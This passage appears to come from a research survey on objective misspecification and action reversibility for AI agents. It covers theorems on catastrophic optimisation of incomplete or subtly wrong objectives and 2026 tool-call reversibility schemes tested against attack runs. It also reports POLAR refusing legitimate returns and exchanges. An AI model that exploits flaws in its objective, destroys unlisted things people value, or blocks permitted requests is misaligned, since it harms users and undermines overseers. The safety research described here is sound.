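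The paper's example is a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers give the system only revenue and engagement as goals, because these are easier to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0.

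| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 16 |
| Best point on the way | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, which makes the failure hard to foresee from early results.

A second theorem in the paper gives two conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad, whichever attributes the designer leaves out. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact.) This typically holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or more costly to increase, the more of it there is. It fails if people are always happy to trade one unit of something for one unit of something else. Second, the minimum of at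 least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Community well-being might meet this condition, but a single photograph doesn't, because the robot can destroy it only once and people lose no more than it was worth.

The model also assumes that the robot always gains from having more of each attribute on its list. This assumption fits a system that maximises revenue, but not a robot that makes one omelette and stops. A limited task therefore gives some protection against an incomplete list, though not if the robot has to damage something missing from the list, such as the photograph, to reach the stove.

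Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that has to keep every attribute omitted from its objective at its starting level. If the objective correctly describes how people value the listed attributes while the others stay fixed, any gain for the robot is a gain for people. This is probably the best mathematical argument for adding a neutral measure to a list of weights. But the proof requires the omitted attributes to stay exactly constant, and a neutral penalty only discourages changes to them. They also concede that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

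The paper's other remedy is for people to keep changing the objective. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing in the worst case, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. The safest policy is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, people can do better by listing the attributes that currently give them the most utility for the resources used, letting the robot work for a short time, and revising the list. In the example, they would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reached 5. They don't have to list everything they value at once, but they must recognise what matters most at each stage, and the robot must leave them able to intervene.

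### When nothing is left out

A complete list of attributes would still not be enough if the weights were badly wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives with missing attributes. Designers might instead use an objective that includes every attribute but simplifies how people trade them off. Cross and colleagues study this case, assuming that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. If people value one of these combinations at $\eta$ or less, and no attribute in it can rise without another falling, then some objective rewards every attribute people care about and still leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to an outcome they value at $\eta$ or less.

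In one example, a restaurant's owners care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and their AI system optimizes for both. For some trade-offs between the two, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

This is consistent with the limit on errors in the weights, because the theorem doesn't limit how far the system's trade-offs can be from the owners'. The damage also depends on which combinations of outcomes are possible. Suppose people value $2a + b$ and the system maximises $a + 2b$. If the possible combinations satisfy $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$, the system achieves 80% of the best value. If they instead satisfy $a + b \le 10$, it puts everything into $b$ and achieves only 50%.

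Two other results in the paper concern objectives that people have tested. For example, a system might be able to set two switches at a junction in four ways, one of which makes two trains crash. People value the crash at 0 and the other three outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. An objective that agrees with them on those three but values the crash at 1 is right in 75% of cases, and an agent that maximises it causes the crash. With many switches, the objective could be right in nearly every case and still have the same flaw. For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues prove that such an objective always exists, however small the permitted error and however rarely the objective may exceed it. The proof adds a very thin spike to people's true values at the worst possible state.

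It therefore matters whether the error is small everywhere or only in most cases. The limit on errors in the weights covers every action, including those nobody has tested. A test on sampled cases does not guarantee this, and a strong optimiser will select for the rare cases in which the objective scores an action too highly. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic objectives exist, and they call the one with the spike "not particularly natural". To say how likely training is to produce a catastrophic objective, they would need a theory of which objectives training favours.

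### Counting the bits

A different way to ask how much a designer must know about values is to measure it in bits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Let $r^*$ be the reward function that describes what people want, and $\hat{r}$ the one the agent has. If the agent's expected performance is at least some safe level $V^{\dagger}$, the information that $\hat{r}$ contains about $r^*$ is at least

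$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^{\dagger}\log_2\frac{V^{\dagger}}{q} + (1-V^{\dagger})\log_2\frac{1-V^{\dagger}}{1-q}\right]$$

Here $q$ is slightly more than the agent would achieve for people by optimising an objective unrelated to their preferences. A capable agent has some chance of bringing about each outcome, averaged over the environments it might find itself in, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by $p$ raises the total because the designer has to identify many safe outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

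With a safe level of 0.5 and a $q$ of 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, which is feasible, since the text of a short novel is about that long. But for an AI system that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them.

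The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. That is plainly false in a kitchen, where anyone who knows that people want the vase whole when the spoon is in the drawer can guess that they want it whole when the spoon is on the table. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this grouping makes little difference if the outcomes in each group are attainable in the same environments. But the robot can reach the group "the vase is whole" in almost any environment by leaving the vase alone, even though each exact arrangement of the kitchen is very hard to bring about. This puts $p$ near 1, and the bound falls to about 2.3 bits.

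So the bound is worrying if people's values consist of countless unrelated details, but not if a few broad conditions that already hold account for most of what matters. Dalrymple's hypothesis depends on the second being true, at least for catastrophes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some objective within that limit gives better results than acting without any information, as long as the agent optimises weakly enough to stay close to the best uninformed policies. The proof assumes that some of those policies turn out better than others. Rough knowledge of values can therefore help a cautious agent, even though it can be dangerous when an agent pursues it as hard as it can. This is a reason to use rough weights in a penalty that restrains a robot rather than as the robot's goal.

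### Checking against a range of weights

If people can't agree on exact weights, they may still agree on a range. None of these papers proposes the rule that follows, which is only an illustration. Let $W$ be a set of weightings that the people concerned accept as reasonable. The robot scores an action under every weighting in the set and keeps the highest score:

$$d_W = \max_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i \ell_i$$

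It may act only if this worst case is below a limit.

Everything depends on how large $W$ is. Suppose it contains every possible weighting of states, so that nobody's preferences are ruled out. The worst case then puts all the weight on whichever state has lost the most reachability. No state can lose more than the baseline state itself, because a robot that can get back to the baseline can go on from there to anything the baseline offered. With $s_t$ as the present state and $s'_t$ as the baseline, the score is therefore

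$$\max_w \sum_s w_s \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

The right-hand side is the unreachability measure, the one this line of research began with. Without discounting or chance, it equals 1 for any loss the robot can't reverse, whether of an egg or a vase. Trying to respect every conceivable preference therefore results in the plain reversibility criterion again, under which a robot cook would never break eggs to make an omelette.

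A smaller set of possible weights does better. Suppose the people in the house agree that the goal "the egg is whole" has a weight between 0 and 0.05 and "the vase is whole" has a weight between 0.6 and 0.9, with the remainder on other goals. With a limit of 0.1, the robot may break the egg, since even the person who cares most about eggs gives that loss a score of 0.05. It may not break the vase, since even the person who cares least about it gives that loss 0.6. This is one way to make "some but not all" exact. The robot only has to know whether each loss falls above or below 0.1, so nobody has to settle whether the vase's weight is 0.7 or 0.8.

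Some things will have weights on both sides of the cutoff. If the household's weights for an old jug range from 0.02 to 0.3, the rule protects the jug, although some of its owners wouldn't mind losing it. The robot could then ask about the jug, as an agent that chooses its questions by minimax regret would.

Adding weightings to the set can raise the worst case but never lower it. One person who gives the egg a weight of 0.2 can rule out the omelette for everybody, so somebody has to decide whose weightings count as reasonable. Economists face the same decision when they define reasonable preferences.

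The rule also doesn't protect a photograph left off the list, unless the designer assigns a range of weights to unlisted things. If every unlisted object might have a weight of up to 0.2, the robot may not break any of them without permission, so the designer has to list what people can spare instead of what they treasure. That is manageable in a kitchen, where eggs, crumbs and packaging make up most of the list. But if the model also tracks air currents, the designer has to exempt those too, because the robot disturbs them whenever it moves.

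### What a certificate would mean

Suppose a verifier proves that a robot's irreversibility score stays below its limit. With either measure, the proof depends on the accuracy of the world model, but what it guarantees to the owner of the vase depends heavily on which measure the designer uses.

| Measure | What the proof establishes within the model | What people still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
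| Neutral count | The robot closes off no more than a given share of states | That the share of states reflects anything people care about |
| Hand-written weights | The weighted loss of the listed items stays below the limit | That the list is complete and the weights are about right |
| Learned weights | The score that the learned function calculates stays below the limit | That the function gives high scores to the losses people mind |
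| Agreed range of weights | The loss stays below the limit under every weighting in the range | That the list is complete and people's real weights are in the range |

A neutral certificate is the easiest to agree on, because two engineers who accept the same model will calculate the same number. It is also the least informative. In the four-state kitchen, a certificate that the robot loses at most half of the states is true whether the robot breaks only the egg or only the heirloom.

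Hand-written weights produce a certificate the owner can read. She can check whether her vase is on the list and object if its weight is too low. But as with Nayebi's theorem, a proof covers only what is on the list.

When the weights are learned, the certificate covers only the neural network's output. A verifier may prove that the network's score never exceeds 0.1, but whether the score matches what people care about is a separate, statistical question. The result about thin spikes shows that good agreement on test cases can't settle that question for a system that searches for exceptions. If somebody could show that the learned weights differ from the right ones by at most 0.2 in total, the score would be wrong by at most 0.1, so a certified limit of 0.1 would guarantee a true loss of at most 0.2. Nobody has a general method for establishing such a bound on the weights.

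A range of weights avoids some of this difficulty. The verifier only has to find the largest value of a weighted sum, which is routine when the range has an upper and a lower limit for each item. Each member of the household whose weights are in the range can then treat the certificate as a guarantee in terms of those weights.

### Many small losses

Even a valid certificate can permit a lot of damage if its limit applies to each action separately. Suppose a house contains twenty keepsakes, each with a weight of 0.05, and the robot may take any action that scores below 0.1 compared with skipping that action. Breaking one keepsake scores 0.05, so the robot could break all twenty, one at a time, and destroy everything the weights were meant to protect without ever exceeding the limit.

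A neutral count has an odder version of this fault. Each breakage scores half as much as the one before. Breaking the first object in a room scores 0.5, so a limit of 0.3 per action stops the robot from doing it. But if a guest breaks the first object, breaking a second scores only 0.25, and the limit no longer stops the robot from breaking the rest one by one.

Risks accumulate in the same way. If a verifier proves that each action is 99.9% likely to leave the vase whole, and the risks are independent, the vase has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand actions. For the vase to have a 99.9% chance of surviving all thousand, each action can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it.

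The obvious correction is to limit the total loss over the whole period instead of the loss from each action. With a total limit of 0.1, the robot could break at most two of the keepsakes. Several robots in the same house would have to share that limit, since otherwise each could use up its own. A total limit also makes it important to credit replacements, because a cook who breaks an egg every morning would exhaust any fixed allowance unless a new egg from the shop cancels the loss of the old one. The verifier can't determine whether a replacement vase should cancel the loss of the heirloom.

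## How reversibility is judged for AI agents that use tools

People who deploy AI agents already have to decide when a replacement cancels a loss. For example, they must decide whether an agent that cancels a flight and then rebooks it for a fee has undone the cancellation. These agents are usually language models that can call tools, which are software functions that edit a file, send an email or issue a refund. In 2026 several groups published schemes that sort such actions by how fully anyone can undo them. In these schemes, people judge each tool by hand instead of calculating which states an agent can still reach, and some of their decisions depend on what they think matters.

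### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November, sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an "accepted equivalent state" at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
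| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission |

Exact restoration has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The principal, the actor whose authority and means of recovery the label describes, must already be able to write that state back without help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the third condition because people may have read it. A tool call takes the class of its worst effect, and a call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

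Waghmare and Sufi deliberately keep severity out of the classes. They point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so they want separate limits on severity. In the kitchen, the classes would probably separate the egg from the heirloom, since the shop sells eggs. But the classes don't rank two things that nobody can replace. Deleting a scratch file with no backup and deleting the only copy of a family's photographs are both R4.

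The classification still reflects some judgments of importance. R3 includes all changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state, so an agent that suspends a colleague's account has taken an R3 action even if it could restore the account a second later. Read literally, the rule also makes carrying a vase across the kitchen an R3 action.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry of labelled tools covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to software. Of these tools, 333 are in R0 and can't change anything. Of the other 203, 115 are in R4. A designer who wants to treat some of those 115 differently from others needs a separate measure of severity.

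Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes with a rough rule based on severity, using 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. They counted how often each rule would have paused the agent to ask for approval. In 29 of the runs, an attacker had achieved a goal that they could link to a particular action.

| When the agent has to ask | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
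|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes or changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| By class, treating web visits as a possible leak | 29 | 1,904 |

The severity rule interrupted harmless work least but missed most of the attacks. The classes did no better than a simple rule about writing until the researchers also counted visiting a web page as a possible disclosure of data. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody knows what the agents or their users would have done after a pause. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about severity in general, but it suggests that deciding what counts as an effect can matter more than grading the effects.

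### One reviewer's ratings

Waghmare and Sufi checked the registry's labels on a sample of 150 tools drawn from all five classes. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed the tools with AI assistance and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. An AI system proposed 139 of these ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for 6. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this comparison does not estimate the registry's accuracy or measure independent agreement.

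Most of the mismatches are in the middle of the scale. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools the registry had put in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the three classes between. Only one of the 31 tools labelled "restorable" kept that label. Because there was a single reviewer, assisted by an AI system, the mismatches may partly reflect that system's tendencies, and some of its suggestions were plainly wrong. But Waghmare and Sufi also trace differences to assumptions about who might observe a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for a possible failure.

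The first of these concerns which effects to count. The scheme labels a message meant for outsiders R4, but if a change merely triggers a notification, the label depends only on whether the agent can undo the change. A reviewer who counted every notification would put many more tools in R4. Almost anything an agent does may alter what somebody knows, so the scheme needs a convention like this one, which reflects a view about which disclosures matter.

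### What has to come back

Even "exact" restoration leaves some things out. Waghmare and Sufi tested it on Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. After a tool saved a new version, they reversed this with one of Git's own commands. They counted the state as restored if the latest saved version, the working files, the changes waiting to be saved and any markers of an unfinished merge were as before. They ignored timestamps, Git's log of earlier positions (the reflog) and saved versions that no longer belong to any branch.

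By that standard, the undo worked in ordinary cases but failed during a merge, because it didn't restore the markers. It would have passed there too if the researchers had ignored the markers, but it would have failed everywhere if they had included the reflog, since Git also logs the undo.

Ignoring the log is sensible for most purposes, because hardly anyone minds an extra line in it. But if the agent had saved a password by mistake, somebody might still be able to retrieve it from the discarded version. Whether the action counts as reversible therefore depends on how the outcome is described, as Armstrong found with his bucket of water.

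The registry treats a similar leftover differently in SQLite, a small database program. If an agent creates a table with automatic numbering and then deletes it, an empty bookkeeping table remains. A person decided that this leftover counts and the one in Git does not, so the tool for creating tables is R2 while the tool for saving a version in Git is R1.

R2 explicitly depends on preferences, because it allows a limited difference that the principal accepts. If Armstrong's robot refilled the bucket from the pool, its owner might well accept the result, and the kick would be R2. The widow would not accept it, but under the definition her view counts only if she is the principal.

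Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file returned it exactly to its starting state and erased the colleague's later work in every test. A method that compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's if the two were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

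These results show that the dispute over baselines also arises in ordinary office software. The saved copy is a starting-state baseline, and the colleague's work corresponds to the sushi customer's meal. The three-way comparison is meant to recover the file as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. That file is hard to define when the agent and the colleague have edited the same line, because the colleague may have been responding to the agent's text.

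A tool's name may not even determine whether recovery is possible. The researchers typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three browsers recovered it from a richer editor. The registry labels closing a tab R3 in every case, which is far too cautious for most tabs but may not be cautious enough for one that holds somebody's only draft.

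### Putting weights on losses

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program of the same name that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. For each call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It scores the sequence, taking the size of the loss into account, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no such sequence.

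A human "curator" writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be undone. Each step's score depends on the kind of undo.

| What the curator has recorded | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | $w$ |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for the action at some loss | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
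| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an outside effect, such as a sent email | 0 |

Here $w$ is the curator's confidence in the entry, from just above 0 to 1, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the weight of what remains lost, such as a cancellation fee or a permanent entry in a record. An undo sequence $\pi$ scores only as well as its weakest step $u$:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

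Suppose the curator is 95% confident that an agent can make up for a changed booking by paying a fee. With a loss weight of 0.1, the step scores $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$, and the agent may go ahead. With a loss weight of 0.2, it scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks the call. What the agent may do therefore depends on how much the curator thinks the fee matters. Kang and colleagues suggest tying all the weights in a domain to a single unit, such as a fraction of the fee. That suits refunds, but it's hard to see how such a unit would measure what a passenger loses by missing a funeral.

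POLAR's weights apply only to losses that somebody can make up for. It scores every irreversible action 0, so a routine confirmation email gets the same score as an email that leaks a customer's medical records. POLAR therefore counts all irreversible losses equally, although it is most important to treat the egg and the heirloom differently when the loss is irreversible.

Taking the minimum also means that small losses don't add up. Twenty steps that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together. POLAR calculates a running total of losses, but uses it only to choose among undo sequences that have already passed.

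Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models as agents and 150 attempted runs in each condition. POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline tasks, it raised the reward for four of the six models by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it for the two strongest models. It also lowered the reward for most models in the shop tasks.

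In the shop, some customers wanted irreversible actions. POLAR blocked one model, gpt-oss-120B, from returning delivered goods 150 times and from exchanging them 103 times, because the curator had recorded both actions as having outside effects. The model's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and Kang and colleagues think that refusing legitimate requests is a plausible reason.

These tests provide little evidence about whether the loss weights helped. For one model, the researchers varied the weights around their chosen values, and the reward changed by at most 0.053, which is within the margin of error. In another test, they let POLAR accept only exact reversals in the airline tasks. No airline tool has an exact reversal, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perhaps the weaker agents made so many mistakes that blocking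 their changes helped, whatever the reason for the block. Nobody independently labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell from the reward how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Grading by consequence as well

Banks have an obvious reason to care about severity. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose twelve classes of action that they grade by reversibility and consequence together. The lower classes cover reading, analysis, drafts and internal records. The upper six are:

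| Class | Example | Stated reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| External communication | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| Bounded transaction | Block a card | Partially reversible |
| Moving funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| Regulatory filing | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| Access and infrastructure change | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
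| Delegation | Create further agents | Amplifying |

Reversibility doesn't fully explain the order of the actions, although Hsu and colleagues call it the "organizing variable". Blocking a card ranks above notifying a customer, even though a block is easier to reverse. A regulatory filing ranks above a wire transfer, but both are irreversible, and the table shows only a difference in legal effect. Delegation comes last, but Hsu and colleagues don't say whether a bank can undo it.

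The last two classes cover actions that increase what an agent can do. Like AUP, the ranking therefore accounts for gains in power, which a count of lost states leaves out.

An action's class doesn't settle how much the action matters. A wire transfer of £5 is in the same class as one of £5 million. Hsu and colleagues handle this difference in other parts of each agent's profile. The profile can cap transactions, and it must describe the cost of failure and the effect on customers and markets. A bank can then inspect each of these judgments separately. Hsu and colleagues also hope that a fixed vocabulary will get two institutions to describe the same agent the same way. The spread of ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's middle classes suggests this will be difficult for actions that people can partly undo.

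### When the user changes the request

An action can also become a loss later, when the user wants something new. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) studies agents that receive a revised request in the middle of a task, and sorts their actions into four classes. An "idempotent" action, such as reading a file, leaves the world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result "acceptable under the new specification", meaning the revised request. An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one whose cost is "prohibitive".

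Both quoted phrases depend on what somebody wants. Suppose an agent has emailed guests about an indoor dinner. If the user later prefers an outdoor barbecue, a correction will probably do, so the email is compensable. If the user later wants to keep the event secret from one of the guests, no second email will help, and the first is irreversible. The agent can't know which of these the user will want when it sends the email.

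Zhai and colleagues nevertheless treat the classes as known before the task begins. They define a task's reversibility ratio as

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools available for task } T}$$

This ratio also counts everything equally, but it counts tools instead of states. A task with nine tools for editing files and one for sending reminders has a ratio of 0.9. The ratio would be the same if the tenth tool released someone's life savings instead of sending reminders.

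Their main result about the cost of revisions does depend on the user's goals, because an action creates a cost only if it conflicts with the revised request. An irreversible payment is no obstacle if the user still wants to make it, but if it conflicts with the revised request, no algorithm can satisfy that request in full. This is close to weighting a lost option by whether anyone will want it, except that the weight becomes known only after the loss.

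In their experiments, a language model decided whether each earlier action conflicted with the new request. An agent that went back only to the first conflicting action produced results of about the same quality as one that started again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5), and it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps instead of 11.41. But the tools were simulated and the researchers had labelled them beforehand, so the experiments test how efficiently an agent recovers once it has the labels.

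### Beyond a list of tools

All four schemes require someone to declare the tools or kinds of action in advance. This makes judging reversibility much easier than it would be for a household robot, which has no list of everything it might do to a vase. Some software agents are more like the robot because they have a tool that runs whatever code they write, which can have almost any effect. Waghmare and Sufi say that their tests don't show that arbitrary code can be classified reliably. Labelling each action separately can also miss the combined effect of several actions. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, though none of them could do all three alone. Success with declared tools therefore wouldn't show that hand-made classes could protect people from a system that finds new ways to act.

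Developers of general-purpose models also give them guidance in ordinary language, which the models have to interpret. This is level 2 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of safety specifications. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) writes that the impact of mistakes "can be reduced by controlling side effects". It also tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. This is a looser version of having an agent ask about a vase before breaking it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

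Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgment over strict rules, but makes exceptions when "the costs of errors are severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical", when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment might invite manipulation. On that reasoning, an action doesn't need a strict rule merely because nobody can undo it.
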